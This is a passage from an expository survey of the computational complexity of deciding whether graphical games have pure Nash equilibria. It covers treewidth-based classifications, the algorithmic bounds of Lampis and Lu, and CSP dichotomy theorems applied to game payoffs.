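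Lemma 19 shows how to do this. Take any directed graph G without sinks and any right-hand hypergraph H. The lemma constructs a game on exactly the graph G that has a pure equilibrium if and only if the coloured hypergraph of G has a homomorphism to H. Each player can choose any vertex of H or one of two "failure actions", T and B. Her payoff depends on the combination that she and her neighbours play:

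1. If the combination is an edge of H in her colour, she gets 100.
2. If it is not, and she plays a vertex of H, she gets −100.
3. If she plays T or B, she gets 0, except in the cases described below, where she gets 1 or −1.

If a homomorphism exists, the players can follow it and all get 100, the highest payoff in the game. This is an equilibrium.

Suppose that some player does not get 100 in an equilibrium. Then none of her actions would give her 100, so she must be playing T or B to avoid −100. Everyone she influences therefore has a neighbour who plays a failure action. Their combinations cannot be edges of H either, so they must also play T or B, and the failure spreads along the arcs.

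It eventually reaches a terminal component, a group of players who can all reach one another along arcs and from which no arc leads out. Since G has no sinks, such a group has at least two players and contains a directed cycle. Jiang and Safari choose one cycle in each terminal component and set up a version of matching pennies around it. When everyone on the cycle plays T or B, one player gains by differing from the player before her, and all the others gain by copying the player before them. If all the others copy, they play the same action as the player who gains by differing, so she wants to switch. So no pure equilibrium can contain a failure action.

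For example, suppose Ann watches Bob, Bob watches Cleo and Cleo watches Ann, forming a ring. Suppose also that H has the vertices 0 and 1, and its edges express three constraints: Ann and Bob must both play 1, Bob must differ from Cleo, and Cleo must match Ann. No choice of values satisfies all three, because Cleo would have to play 1 to match Ann and 0 to differ from Bob. If Ann is the player who gains by differing, her payoffs are as follows.

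| Bob plays | Ann plays 0 | Ann plays 1 | Ann plays T | Ann plays B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| T | −100 | −100 | −1 | 1 |
| B | −100 | −100 | 1 | −1 |

If Bob plays 1, Ann plays 1 and Cleo matches her, so Bob switches to 0. Ann then has no value that satisfies her constraint, so she plays a failure action, T or B. Cleo must then play a failure action too, and so must Bob. Once all three are playing failure actions, Cleo copies Ann, Bob copies Cleo, and Ann wants to differ from Bob. If Cleo's constraint instead required her to differ from Ann, the game would have an equilibrium in which Ann and Bob play 1, Cleo plays 0, and everyone gets 100.

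Lemma 19 covers only graphs without sinks, so for classes that contain other graphs, the proof must also show that a fast algorithm for games on the original graphs would give one for games on the reduced graphs. The reduced graph that an algorithm receives doesn't indicate which members of the class it came from. Jiang and Safari point out that the removed players might carry useful information, even though they don't affect the answer.

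They solve this by listing the members of the class until they find one that reduces to the given graph, then running the algorithm on that larger graph, for example by giving the extra players constant payoffs. The search may take far longer than polynomial time, but its length depends only on the given graph, which is the parameter, so the procedure is still fixed-parameter tractable. This is enough because Grohe's theorem also rules out fixed-parameter tractability.

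### Does the direction of influence help?

Gottlob and colleagues used undirected graphs because they thought directed graphs, except in the acyclic cases, "do not help very much" in finding games with efficient algorithms. They also warned that games can be hard even when the only cycles in their graphs are trivial, such as two players who influence each other.

In the paper's example, players X₁ to Xₙ all have C as their only neighbour, while C and D are each other's only neighbours. The X players influence nobody, so we can remove them, and the existence of an equilibrium depends only on C and D. The X players' actions are still linked in equilibrium, because they all respond to C. For a hard case, the influence has to run the other way, as in the paper's tree-shaped game, where the variable players influence T, and T and H influence each other, so every player influences someone.

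Whether the problem is easy can depend on where the cycle is. One example is a k-by-k grid whose arcs run right and down, with an added player Z joined to one corner.

| How Z is joined to the grid | Players in the reduced graph | Deciding existence as k grows |
|---|---|---|
| The bottom-right corner influences Z | 0 | always yes |
| Z and the top-left corner influence each other | 2 | polynomial time |
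| Z and the bottom-right corner influence each other | k² + 1 | hard unless FPT = W[1] |

In the second case, removal starts at the bottom-right corner and moves back through the grid until only the top-left corner and Z remain. In the third, every player in the grid has a chain of influence to the cycle, so no player is ever a sink. The last two graphs both have a single cycle of length two and are the same if we ignore arc directions, so an algorithm based only on the undirected graph would treat them alike.

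Gottlob and colleagues' warning is therefore correct for the third graph, but the second shows that direction can make a cyclic class easy. Their warning is informal and does not limit in-degree or how the input describes the payoffs. Jiang and Safari's theorem requires bounded in-degree and payoff tables. Under those conditions, direction helps only by allowing sinks to be removed, and whether the problem is easy then depends only on the undirected treewidth of the remaining graph.

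Researchers had proposed several measures of how far a directed graph is from being acyclic, including directed treewidth, D-width, DAG-width and Kelly-width. Jiang and Safari considered whether one of these describes the easy games better. Their classification shows that none does, because the third graph in the table is almost acyclic by all of these measures and still belongs to a hard class. Lampis and Lu cite this result as their reason for using undirected measures even though their games have directed graphs.

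### Players who share a payoff function

Many games on a hard class of graphs can be easy because their players have something in common. Jiang and Safari capture one such feature with coloured hypergraphical games, in which players whose edges have the same colour have the same payoff function. Each player still has exactly one edge, with herself first, and everyone has the same number of actions. The order of the other players in an edge matters because it shows each one's role in the payoff function. For example, two shopkeepers may both care more about the shop on their left than the one on their right.

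Shared colours allow a homomorphism from the hypergraph to a smaller part of itself. By Theorem 14, if FPT ≠ W[1], a recursively enumerable class of these hypergraphs with bounded arity is easy exactly when the reduced hypergraphs have bounded treewidth up to homomorphic equivalence.

Jiang and Safari illustrate this in their Example 4, where the players are l₁ to lₘ, r₁ to rₘ, and a pair xᵢⱼ and yᵢⱼ for every i and j from 1 to m. There are four colours:

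- All the l players share one payoff function, which depends only on the player's own action. The r players share another of the same sort.
- Each xᵢⱼ has the edge (xᵢⱼ, yᵢⱼ, lᵢ, rⱼ), and all these edges have the same colour.
- Each yᵢⱼ has the edge (yᵢⱼ, xᵢⱼ, lᵢ, rⱼ), in the fourth colour.

The paper gives the number of players as m² + 2m, but this counts only one of the two sets of m² players. By its description, there are m players of type l, m of type r, m² of type x and m² of type y, which makes 2m² + 2m. For m = 10, there are 220 players, not 120.

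Every l player appears in an edge with every r player, so the primal graph has treewidth at least m. But if we map all the l players to l₁, all the r players to r₁, all the x players to x₁₁ and all the y players to y₁₁, every edge maps to an edge of the same colour. The hypergraph is therefore equivalent to its part on these four players, which has treewidth 3.

If the four players have a pure equilibrium, every other player can copy whichever of the four has the same type. Each player then faces the same situation as the player she copies, so nobody gains by switching. Conversely, any equilibrium of the whole game includes an equilibrium of the four, since none of them depends on anyone outside the four. With 220 players and two actions each, checking the four players' 16 combinations of actions is enough. If each player had her own payoff function, this shortcut would not exist and the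 class would be hard.

Players who share a payoff function may still have to play different actions in equilibrium. Suppose two players, x and y, each get 1 for choosing differently from the other and 0 otherwise. They have the same payoff function, but they play different actions in both pure equilibria. The hypergraph has the edges (x, y) and (y, x) in one colour. Merging x and y would require an edge (x, x), which does not exist, so the hypergraph is its own core.

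The hardness proof also needs a new source of instability, because matching pennies gives the players different payoff functions. If all the players on a cycle share one payoff function, one player cannot want to differ while the others copy. With two failure actions, a cycle of copiers is stable when everyone plays the same action, and an even cycle of players who all want to differ is stable when the actions alternate.

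Jiang and Safari therefore use 2n + 1 numbered failure actions for a game with n players. A player with neighbours who play failure actions does best by playing one more than the highest number among them, and after 2n + 1 the count goes back to n + 1. In a group where everyone can reach everyone else and no outsider interferes, we can start from any player and trace back to the neighbour with the highest number, then to that neighbour's highest-numbered neighbour, and so on, until someone appears twice. This gives a cycle around which each number is one more than the last. To return to its starting value, the count would have to pass through all n + 1 numbers from n + 1 to 2n + 1, which is impossible because the cycle has at most n players. The numbers from 1 to n let failure pass through players who are on no cycle before it reaches such a group.

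### Large neighbourhoods, construction and counting

Jiang and Safari leave out classes of unbounded in-degree because, they say, the payoff tables would be impractically large. Their proof also depends on bounded in-degree, since if H has v vertices, a player with d neighbours needs a table of (v + 2)ᵈ⁺¹ entries, which is polynomial in v only for fixed d. Without the bound, treewidth would also be the wrong measure, and games in which every player depends on every other are a counterexample.

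For CSPs of unbounded arity, Marx replaces treewidth with submodular width. Its definition uses functions that assign a number to every set of variables, such that enlarging a set never lowers its value, and adding a variable to a set never raises the value by more than adding it to any subset of that set. A hypergraph has small submodular width if, for every such function that assigns at most 1 to each hyperedge, some tree decomposition has only bags with small values. The decomposition can differ from one function to another. Marx's algorithm uses this by splitting a CSP into several parts and solving each with a decomposition that suits it.

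Marx proved that CSPs of bounded submodular width are fixed-parameter tractable, with the hypergraph as the parameter. The result also applies to graphical games, because a game's Nash constraints are never longer than its payoff tables. Bounded submodular width covers strictly more classes of hypergraphs than bounded fractional hypertree width.

There is no matching hardness result for games. Marx proved that unbounded submodular width makes CSPs intractable, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The classification for bounded in-degree needs only the weaker assumption that FPT ≠ W[1]. Marx's proof also concerns constraints given as lists of allowed combinations, whereas a payoff table includes the forbidden combinations as well. He notes that a longer description of the same constraints can make polynomial time easier to achieve.

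Jiang and Safari also leave open the problems of finding and counting equilibria. For the easy classes of ordinary graphical games, finding one takes little extra work. The two-pass method finds an equilibrium of the reduced game, and the algorithm then puts the removed players back in reverse order, giving each a best response.

Shared payoff functions make construction harder, because it may be easy to decide whether a homomorphism exists but hard to find one. Bulatov and colleagues give a construction that shows this for homomorphisms in general. One case uses graphs made up of a triangle and a separate 3-colourable graph A. Such a graph is equivalent to the triangle alone, so it is easy to decide whether it has a homomorphism to any given target. If the target is itself a triangle, the answer is always yes, but finding a homomorphism means finding a 3-colouring of A. Doing this in polynomial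 time would put 3-colouring in P. The difficulty disappears when the map to the core is known, as in Example 4, where everyone can copy one of the four players.

Counting pure equilibria is harder than deciding whether one exists, even on acyclic graphs. A Boolean circuit with n inputs can be turned into a game by making each input and gate a player. The input players have constant payoffs, and the gate players do best by computing their gates correctly. One more player chooses heads or tails. She is indifferent if the circuit's output is true and prefers heads if it is false. Each of the 2ⁿ possible inputs then gives one equilibrium, or two if it makes the output true, so the number of equilibria is 2ⁿ plus the number of satisfying inputs. For the circuit "x and y", this is 4 + 1 = 5. An algorithm that counts equilibria in these games could therefore count satisfying inputs, which is #P-complete,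 although the graph is acyclic and no player needs more than two neighbours.

Dalmau and Jonsson classified the counting version of the homomorphism problem in 2004, and Jiang and Safari suggest adapting their own reductions to it. A classification for counting equilibria could not rely on removing sinks in the same way, because doing so discards ties that affect the count.

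## How running time depends on width and number of neighbours

For each fixed treewidth, deciding whether a graphical game has a pure equilibrium takes polynomial time. The exponent can grow with the treewidth, and for about a decade researchers were wrong about how fast it grows. Lampis and Lu corrected the error in 2026 and found faster algorithms, two of which are probably the best possible.

### Where the exponent comes from

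Let α be the largest number of actions any player has, Δ the largest number of neighbours, and tw the width of a tree decomposition of the dependency graph that comes with the input. The standard algorithm takes time

α^((Δ+1)·tw) × ‖G‖^O(1),

where ‖G‖ is the length of the game's description.

Before an algorithm drops a player, it has to check that she plays a best response, which requires her action and those of her neighbours. The hypertree and Markov random field methods therefore both add her neighbours to every bag that contains her. The enlarged bags have at most (Δ+1)(tw+1) players, so each list has at most α^((Δ+1)(tw+1)) combinations. This is α^(Δ+1) times the main factor in the formula. The extra factor is the size of one payoff table if a player has Δ neighbours and everyone has α actions, so it is no larger than the input, and ‖G‖^O(1) absorbs it.

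With two actions, three neighbours and treewidth 10, the main factor is 2^40, about 1.1 trillion.

### The error in a faster algorithm

Thomas and van Leeuwen (2015) claimed to have removed Δ from the exponent. Their theorem gives a running time of α^tw × ‖G‖^O(1), which would reduce the 2^40 in the example to 2^10. Thomas's master's thesis, *Games on Graphs* (2011), had already proposed a dynamic programming approach, which solves a problem piece by piece and stores the partial results.

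The algorithm moves through the tree decomposition and forgets a player once no later bag contains her. For each player still in the bag, it stores her action and her best response to the neighbours it has forgotten. But her best response depends on all her neighbours, including those the algorithm has not reached yet.

Lampis and Lu demonstrate the problem with a game of four players who have two actions each. Players 1 and 4 have constant payoffs, while the payoffs of players 2 and 3 depend on all four players' actions. If players 1 and 4 play the same action, player 2 wants to match player 3, and player 3 wants to differ from player 2. If players 1 and 4 play different actions, players 2 and 3 swap goals. Each row of the table covers four joint strategies.

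| Players 1 and 4 | Players 2 and 3 | Who gains by switching |
|---|---|---|
| same action | same action | 3 |
| same action | different actions | 2 |
| different actions | same action | 2 |
| different actions | different actions | 3 |

Someone wants to switch in all 16 joint strategies, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

The dependency graph has a tree decomposition with the bags {1,2,3}, {2,3} and {2,3,4}, in that order. The algorithm discards player 1's action when it moves to the second bag. It has not yet reached player 4, so it cannot rule out any combination of actions for players 2 and 3. Suppose these two play the same action. Player 2 is then satisfied if players 1 and 4 match, and player 3 is satisfied if they differ. These requirements conflict, but the algorithm cannot detect this when it reaches player 4 because it no longer has player 1's action. It therefore accepts the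 combination and reports an equilibrium. A correct algorithm has to keep player 1's action until it has player 4's as well.

Thomas and van Leeuwen also describe updating the payoff tables when the algorithm forgets a player, by keeping only the entries in her neighbours' tables that are consistent with her action. Lampis and Lu point out that this requires a separate version of a table for each combination of actions by the forgotten neighbours. With ten forgotten neighbours and two actions each, a table has 1,024 versions. The published running time does not count these versions, and counting them would bring Δ back into the exponent.

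### Hardness with two actions

No other algorithm can achieve α^O(tw) × ‖G‖^O(1) either, unless FPT = W[1]. Lampis and Lu prove this by a reduction from multicoloured clique, a W[1]-hard version of the clique problem. The task is to decide whether a graph whose vertices are divided into k groups of n has a clique with one vertex from each group.

The reduction builds a game with two actions per player:

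1. For each group, it creates ⌈log₂ n⌉ selectors, players with constant payoffs. Their actions, read as a string of bits, name one vertex of the group.
2. For each pair of groups, it creates a checker who watches the selectors of both groups. She does best by playing 1 if the two named vertices are adjacent and 0 otherwise.
3. For each checker, it adds a conditional matching pennies pair, which has no stable outcome unless she plays 1.

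In a pure equilibrium, every checker plays 1, so the k named vertices are all adjacent to each other and form a clique. Conversely, if the graph has a clique of size k, the selectors can name its vertices, and the game has a pure equilibrium.

The resulting graph has a small vertex cover, which is a set of vertices that includes at least one end of every edge. Selectors have edges only to checkers, so the 3k(k−1)/2 checkers and pennies players form a vertex cover whose size does not depend on n. The treewidth is also at most 3k(k−1)/2, because a tree decomposition can use one bag per selector, containing that selector and the whole cover.

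For three groups of 1,000 vertices, the game has 30 selectors, three checkers and six pennies players. The vertex cover has nine players. Each checker has 22 neighbours, including her pennies pair, so her table has 2^23 entries, about 8.4 million. This is large but manageable, since she already has to distinguish a million pairs of vertices. Increasing each group to a million vertices would add ten selectors per group, but the vertex cover would still have nine players.

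If the 2015 theorem were correct, its algorithm would decide this game in time 2^9 times a polynomial. For k groups, the factor would be at most 2^(3k(k−1)/2), which depends only on k. Writing out the payoff tables takes 2ᵏ × n^O(1) time, which is also a function of k times a polynomial in n. Multicoloured clique would therefore be fixed-parameter tractable, and FPT would equal W[1].

### Why fixed treewidth is still easy

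This hardness result still allows polynomial time at each fixed treewidth. The main factor in the standard algorithm's running time is (α^(Δ+1))^tw, and α^(Δ+1) is at most about the input size ‖G‖, so the algorithm takes roughly ‖G‖^tw time. In the clique game, a checker has about 2 log₂ n neighbours and her table has between 8n² and 32n² entries. The main factor is then roughly n^(2·tw), whose exponent grows with the treewidth. The reduction shows that no algorithm can avoid such growth unless FPT = W[1].

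It also does not contradict Jiang and Safari's classification, which assumes bounded in-degree. The number of neighbours in the clique games grows with log n, so no class of bounded in-degree contains all of them. If α and Δ are both bounded, the standard algorithm already runs in FPT time with treewidth as the parameter.

Whether the problem is hard also depends on the choice of parameter. Jiang and Safari use the size of the whole graph, and their hard games need an unlimited number of actions. With two actions per player, the problem is fixed-parameter tractable in the size of the graph, because an algorithm can try all 2ᴺ joint strategies of N players. The clique games are hard only when the parameter, such as treewidth, can stay small while the number of players grows.

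The reduction also explains why the polynomial-time algorithm for logarithmic treewidth in *Computing Pure Nash Equilibria via Markov Random Fields* requires bounded neighbourhoods. Suppose an algorithm did not need this bound. Adding n idle players to the clique game brings its treewidth below the logarithm of the number of players whenever log₂ n is at least 3k(k−1)/2, so the algorithm would decide in polynomial time whether the clique exists. For smaller n, the graph's size is bounded by a function of k, so we could try every choice of k vertices. Together, these two cases would give an FPT algorithm for multicoloured clique.

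### Pathwidth, cutwidth and the co-neighbour graph

Since Δ has to stay in the exponent for treewidth, Lampis and Lu ask how much it has to contribute. The answer depends on how narrow a decomposition we can find for the co-neighbour graph, which is the primal graph of the game's CSP. Given a decomposition of width w, the usual CSP algorithm takes α^(w+1) × ‖G‖^O(1) time.

Lampis and Lu start from the treewidth, pathwidth and cutwidth of the dependency graph. Pathwidth is the smallest width of a path decomposition, which is a tree decomposition whose tree is a path. If the players are arranged in a line, some number of arcs crosses each gap between consecutive players. Cutwidth is the smallest that the largest of these numbers can be over all orders of the players. Two players who influence each other contribute two arcs.

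FRIENDS has pathwidth 2, with the bags {George, Pauline, Frank}, {Frank, Robert} and {Robert, Mary}. If the friends stand in the order George, Pauline, Frank, Robert, Mary, then 2, 3, 2 and 1 arcs cross the four gaps. Every order has a gap crossed by at least 3 arcs, so the cutwidth is 3.

Treewidth is at most pathwidth, which is at most cutwidth, but the gaps can be large. A complete binary tree has treewidth 1, but its pathwidth grows with its height. A star in which the centre and each of 100 outer players influence each other has pathwidth 1 and cutwidth 100.

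Lampis and Lu prove the following bounds, where ⌊x⌋ is x rounded down, pw is the width of a given path decomposition, and ctw is the width of a given order.

| Given | Width of the co-neighbour graph is at most | Main factor in the running time |
|---|---|---|
| tree decomposition | ⌊2Δ/3 + 1⌋·tw + 2⌊2Δ/3⌋ | α^(⌊2Δ/3 + 1⌋·tw) |
| path decomposition | ⌊Δ/2 + 1⌋·pw + 2⌊Δ/2⌋ | α^(⌊Δ/2 + 1⌋·pw) |
| order of the players | ctw + Δ | α^ctw |

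### Storing the smaller half of a neighbourhood

The improvement comes from storing only some of each player's neighbours at any time. As the algorithm moves along a path decomposition, it stores either the neighbours it has already reached or those it has not, whichever set is smaller. For a player with neighbours A, B and C, reached in that order, the algorithm works as follows.

| Neighbours met so far | Neighbours' actions stored for her |
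|---|---|
| none | none |
| A | A's |
| A and B | C's |
| A, B and C | none |

Suppose a player has three neighbours, A, B and C, and the algorithm reaches them in that order. It has to store the actions of the neighbours it has reached until it checks her constraint. When it reaches B, it tries every action for C and checks the constraint with all three neighbours at once. It then no longer needs the actions of A and B for this constraint, but it keeps its guess for C until it reaches C. Except during the check, it stores the action of at most one of her neighbours, whereas the standard algorithm stores all three throughout.

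In general, the algorithm stores at most ⌊Δ/2⌋ neighbours for each player in the bag. Each player needs only one check, because the set of neighbours already met only grows, and that check needs one additional bag containing her whole neighbourhood. The algorithm can do the checks one at a time, so they add only a small term that does not multiply the width.

The saving is smaller for tree decompositions because three parts of the tree can meet at one bag. Suppose a player has six neighbours, two in each part, and the algorithm works upwards from two of the parts. If it checks her constraint where the parts meet or later, it has to store the four neighbours in the lower parts. If it checks her constraint earlier, inside one of the lower parts, it has to store guesses for the four neighbours in the other two parts. Either way, it stores two thirds of her neighbours.

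For cutwidth, the algorithm goes through the players in order. At each gap between consecutive players, it stores the influencing player's action for every arc that crosses the gap, so it stores at most ctw actions. To check a player's constraint, it temporarily adds her and all her neighbours. This multiplies the running time by at most α^(Δ+1), which, as before, is covered by the factor for the input size. A player with many neighbours still makes the problem harder, because in any order at least half of her arcs go to one side of her, so the cutwidth is at least Δ/2.

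The next table compares the methods for α = 2, Δ = 3 and a width of 10. The last column includes the smaller terms that the main factor leaves out.

| Method | Main factor | Longest list |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, treewidth 10 | 2^40, about 1.1 trillion | 2^44 |
| New, treewidth 10 | 2^30, about 1.1 billion | 2^35 |
| New, pathwidth 10 | 2^20, about a million | 2^23 |
| New, cutwidth 10 | 2^10, about a thousand | 2^14 |

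The rows usually describe different games, because a graph of treewidth 10 may have a much larger pathwidth. With three neighbours, the path method has a smaller main factor than the tree method only if the pathwidth is less than 1.5 times the treewidth.

The new bound also helps when treewidth is logarithmic. In the earlier example with two actions, four neighbours and treewidth log₂ n, it lowers the limit on the lists from 32n⁵ combinations to 32n³.

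### Whether the bounds can improve further

Lampis and Lu show that better decompositions of the co-neighbour graph cannot lower the fractions ½ and ⅔. For pathwidth, they construct grid-like graphs whose co-neighbour graphs contain much larger grids. One of these graphs has at most three neighbours per player and pathwidth at most 11, while its co-neighbour graph has pathwidth at least 20, compared with an upper bound of 24. For treewidth, they join three of these graphs so that each central player has a third of her neighbours in each direction.

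This leaves open whether a completely different algorithm could be faster. They address that question for pathwidth and cutwidth using a hypothesis from Lampis's *The Primal Pathwidth SETH* (2024). The primal graph of a 3-SAT formula joins variables that occur in the same clause. Given a path decomposition of this graph of width pw, dynamic programming decides whether the formula is satisfiable in 2^pw × n^O(1) time, where n is the number of variables. The hypothesis, called pw-SETH, is that no algorithm does this in (2−ε)^pw × n^O(1) time for any ε > 0.

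Lampis proved that many other improvements in running time are possible if and only if pw-SETH is false. One is an algorithm that decides in (3−ε)^pw × n^O(1) time whether a graph has a 3-colouring. The hypothesis also has an equivalent form for CSPs with more than two values. A faster algorithm for any of these problems would therefore give faster algorithms for all of them, which makes the hypothesis more convincing than a separate conjecture about each problem.

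Lampis and Lu prove that pw-SETH is false if and only if, for some α, some odd Δ of at least 3 and some ε > 0, an algorithm for games can replace α with α − ε in the pathwidth bound. The same equivalence holds for the cutwidth bound. One direction is immediate, because the translation turns a faster CSP algorithm into a faster algorithm for games.

The other direction starts from a CSP with a path decomposition and builds a game. Each bag becomes a row of players, one per variable, and each player chooses its variable's value. Each row also has a checker and a pennies pair to enforce one constraint. The construction must still ensure that a variable's players in different rows choose the same value.

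For the cutwidth result, each player wants to match her copy in the next row. The resulting game has cutwidth at most pw + 4, where pw is the width of the CSP's decomposition. An algorithm that improved on α^ctw for games would therefore improve on α^pw for CSPs.

For pathwidth, the construction divides each row into groups of k players, with one pivot per group. The pivot's payoff depends on the other k − 1 players in her group and all k copies in the next row, so she has 2k − 1 neighbours. Her best response is to match her own copy exactly when the others match theirs. A pennies pair is unstable unless the pivot matches her copy, so in any pure equilibrium all players in the group match their copies. Only the pivots connect a row to the next, so the game's pathwidth is at most pw/k + 7.

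For example, suppose k = 2, so Δ = 3, and the CSP has pathwidth 1,000. The game then has pathwidth at most 507, and the main factor for deciding it is α^(2 × 507) = α^1014. An algorithm that reduced this exponent by a tenth would decide the CSP with a main factor of about α^913, which is less than α^1000.

The construction always gives an odd number of neighbours, so the lower bound does not match the algorithm's running time when Δ is even. With four neighbours, the algorithm's main factor is α^(3·pw), but the lower bound comes from games with three neighbours and rules out only improvements on α^(2·pw).

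A similar gap remains for treewidth. The lower bound for pathwidth applies to treewidth too, because treewidth is never larger. With two actions, three neighbours and treewidth 10, the best known main factor is 2^30, while the hypothesis only rules out improving on 2^20. Lampis and Lu call this the most intriguing question they leave open. Because of the difference between ⅔ and ½, they suspect that this is one of the very few problems that are harder for treewidth than for pathwidth.

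### What the refutation of ETH changes

Much of the original case for pw-SETH came from the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH). SETH states that for every ε > 0 there is some k for which no algorithm solves k-SAT, the version of SAT with at most k literals per clause, in (2−ε)ⁿ time. SETH implies both pw-SETH and the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), so the refutation of ETH in October 2026 also refuted SETH.

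Two algorithms refuted ETH, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Anthropic's result, in *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), has a computer-checked proof. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives the running time as 2^O(n log log n / √log n) for k-SAT with any fixed k. The algorithms have no practical use so far. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

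These algorithms do not refute pw-SETH, because their running time depends on the number of variables, which can be far larger than the pathwidth. If a formula has n variables and pathwidth √n, dynamic programming takes 2^√n times a polynomial, while the running time of the new algorithms has an exponent close to n.

pw-SETH also has support that does not depend on SETH. Greilhuber, Marx and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tight Algorithms for Conservative Finite-Valued CSPs Parameterized by Treewidth* that it follows from CNF-SETH, a conjecture weaker than SETH. CNF-SETH states that no algorithm decides formulas with clauses of any length in (2−ε)ⁿ times a polynomial in the numbers of variables and clauses. Nobody had refuted CNF-SETH by November 2026. Lampis also derived pw-SETH from the Set Cover Conjecture, which has no known relation to SETH.

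The new algorithms for games and the equivalence with pw-SETH do not depend on any of these hypotheses. However, a stronger hypothesis of the same kind has turned out to be false, so the evidence that the pathwidth and cutwidth bounds are optimal is weaker than when Lampis and Lu published the bounds.

The hardness result for treewidth assumes only that FPT ≠ W[1]. In November 2026, Vassilevska Williams and Zamir published a faster algorithm for finding cliques. Brunner and colleagues note that for multicoloured clique with k groups of k vertices, this algorithm improves only the constant in the exponent.

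## Restricting the payoffs instead of the graph

Jiang and Safari classified games by their graphs and allowed any payoffs. The other way to find easy games is to allow any graph and restrict the payoffs. For CSPs, this means restricting which combinations of values a constraint may allow, and researchers know exactly which restrictions make a CSP easy. A class of games is easy if it reduces to an easy class of CSPs, but it may also be easy when the CSP class is hard.

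### Schaefer's theorem and its successor

A constraint language is a set of relations, each of which is a list of allowed combinations of values. A CSP over the language can have any number of constraints on any variables, as long as each constraint uses a relation from the language. Schaefer proved in 1978 that if variables can take only two values, then for any finite language, deciding whether a CSP over it has a solution either takes polynomial time or is NP-complete. If P ≠ NP, some other problems in NP are neither solvable in polynomial time nor NP-complete.

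The dividing line depends on polymorphisms, which are operations that turn allowed combinations into allowed combinations. For example, the relation "x and y differ" allows (0,1) and (1,0), and adding three values modulo 2 is a polymorphism of it. Applying this operation position by position to (0,1), (0,1) and (1,0) gives (1,0), which the relation allows. Every other choice of three allowed combinations also gives an allowed combination.

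By Schaefer's theorem, the constraint satisfaction problem over a Boolean language is solvable in polynomial time if at least one of six operations is a polymorphism of all the language's relations, and NP-complete otherwise. None of the six is a polymorphism of the relation "x, y and z are not all equal", so the problem is NP-complete for any Boolean language that contains it.

| Operation | Constraints it preserves | Why "not all equal" fails |
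|---|---|---|
| always 0 | those that allow all zeros | 000 is forbidden |
| always 1 | those that allow all ones | 111 is forbidden |
| AND | clauses with at most one unnegated variable | 100 and 011 give 000 |
| OR | clauses with at most one negated variable | 100 and 011 give 111 |
| majority of three | clauses with at most two variables | 100, 010 and 001 give 000 |
| sum of three modulo 2 | linear equations modulo 2 | 100, 010 and 001 give 111 |

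Polymorphisms are useful because they also combine solutions. If AND preserves every constraint, combining all the solutions with AND gives the smallest solution. An algorithm can find it by setting every variable to 0 and then changing variables to 1 only when the constraints force it.

Feder and Vardi conjectured in 1993 that the same split holds for any finite set of values, and Bulatov and Zhuk proved this independently in 2017. Bulatov (2025), in *A dichotomy theorem for nonuniform CSPs*, gives the criterion for languages that can also fix a variable to any single value. Such a language is easy if it has a weak near-unanimity polymorphism, and otherwise it is NP-complete. This is an operation w with at least two inputs for which w(x,…,x) = x and

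w(y,x,…,x) = w(x,y,x,…,x) = … = w(x,…,x,y).

If all the inputs but one are equal, the position of the different one does not affect the output. AND, OR, majority and the sum of three inputs all have this property. The relation "x and y differ" on three values, which expresses map colouring with three colours, has no polymorphism with this property.

### Games as linear equations

If all the Nash constraints of a family of graphical games come from an easy language, deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists takes polynomial time on any graph. Linear equations are a good example. Suppose three players in a ring each choose 0 or 1 and want to differ from the previous player. Modulo 2, two values differ exactly when their sum is 1, so the Nash constraints are

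x₁ + x₃ = 1,
x₂ + x₁ = 1,
x₃ + x₂ = 1.

Every variable occurs twice, so the left-hand sides add up to 0 modulo 2. The right-hand sides add up to 3, which is 1 modulo 2. The equations therefore have no solution, so the game has no pure equilibrium.

With four players, the right-hand sides add up to 4, which is 0 modulo 2, so there is no contradiction. The fourth equation follows from the other three, and choosing x₁ determines everyone else's action. The two solutions, 0101 and 1010, are the game's pure equilibria.

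Rings are easy even without the equations because they have treewidth 2, but the equations also work on dense networks. Suppose each player's best response depends only on whether an odd or even number of her neighbours play 1. Gaussian elimination then takes about n³ steps to decide whether an n-player game has an equilibrium, however many neighbours each player has. If a solution exists and r of the equations are independent, the game has exactly 2ⁿ⁻ʳ equilibria.

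### One constraint per player

Hardness does not transfer in the same way. A CSP can put several conflicting constraints on the same variable, but each player has a single Nash constraint, which she can satisfy whatever the other players do. A language can therefore be NP-complete even though every game whose Nash constraints belong to it is easy.

For example, suppose there are four types of player. One always plays 0 and another always plays 1. The third plays 1 if both her neighbours do, and the fourth plays 1 if at least one of her two neighbours does. None of Schaefer's six operations preserves all four constraints, so CSPs over this language are NP-complete. But every game with these players has a pure equilibrium. We can find one by starting with everyone at 0 and letting players switch to 1 when that is their best response. A switch never makes 1 less attractive to the others, so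 nobody wants to switch back, and the process ends after at most one switch per player.

Kosub (2008), in *Dichotomy Results for Fixed-Point Existence Problems for Boolean Dynamical Systems*, classified the closely related problem of deciding whether a Boolean dynamical system has a fixed point, which is a state that no update changes. Such a system is a network of cells that each hold 0 or 1 and update it by a fixed function. If every player in a game has two actions and always exactly one best response, we can treat the players as cells that update to their best responses. The game's pure equilibria are then the system's fixed points.

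Kosub's theorem concerns families of functions that are closed under composition and families of graphs that are closed under taking minors. A function is self-dual if flipping all its inputs flips its output. Deciding whether a fixed point exists is NP-complete if the functions include all the self-dual ones and the graphs include all the planar ones. Otherwise it takes polynomial time, provided that the input lists each function as a table. It follows from Post's classification of Boolean functions that a closed family without all the self-dual functions must be of at least one of these kinds:

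- Every function gives 0 when all its inputs are 0, so the all-zero state is a fixed point.
- Every function gives 1 when all its inputs are 1, so the all-one state is a fixed point.
- Every function is monotone, meaning that raising an input never lowers the output.
- Every function is linear modulo 2.

Schaefer's theorem also covers three of these kinds, but not the monotone functions, which include those of the four types of player above. *Dichotomy Results for Fixed Point Counting in Boolean Dynamical Systems* (2008) shows that the linear functions are the only family for which counting fixed points stays tractable however the functions are represented and however many arguments they take.

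Kosub's theorem usually does not cover games in which all players share one payoff function, because it applies to families of functions closed under composition, and a single function rarely forms such a family. To prove these games hard, researchers have to build gadgets from that one function.

### Payoffs that depend only on numbers

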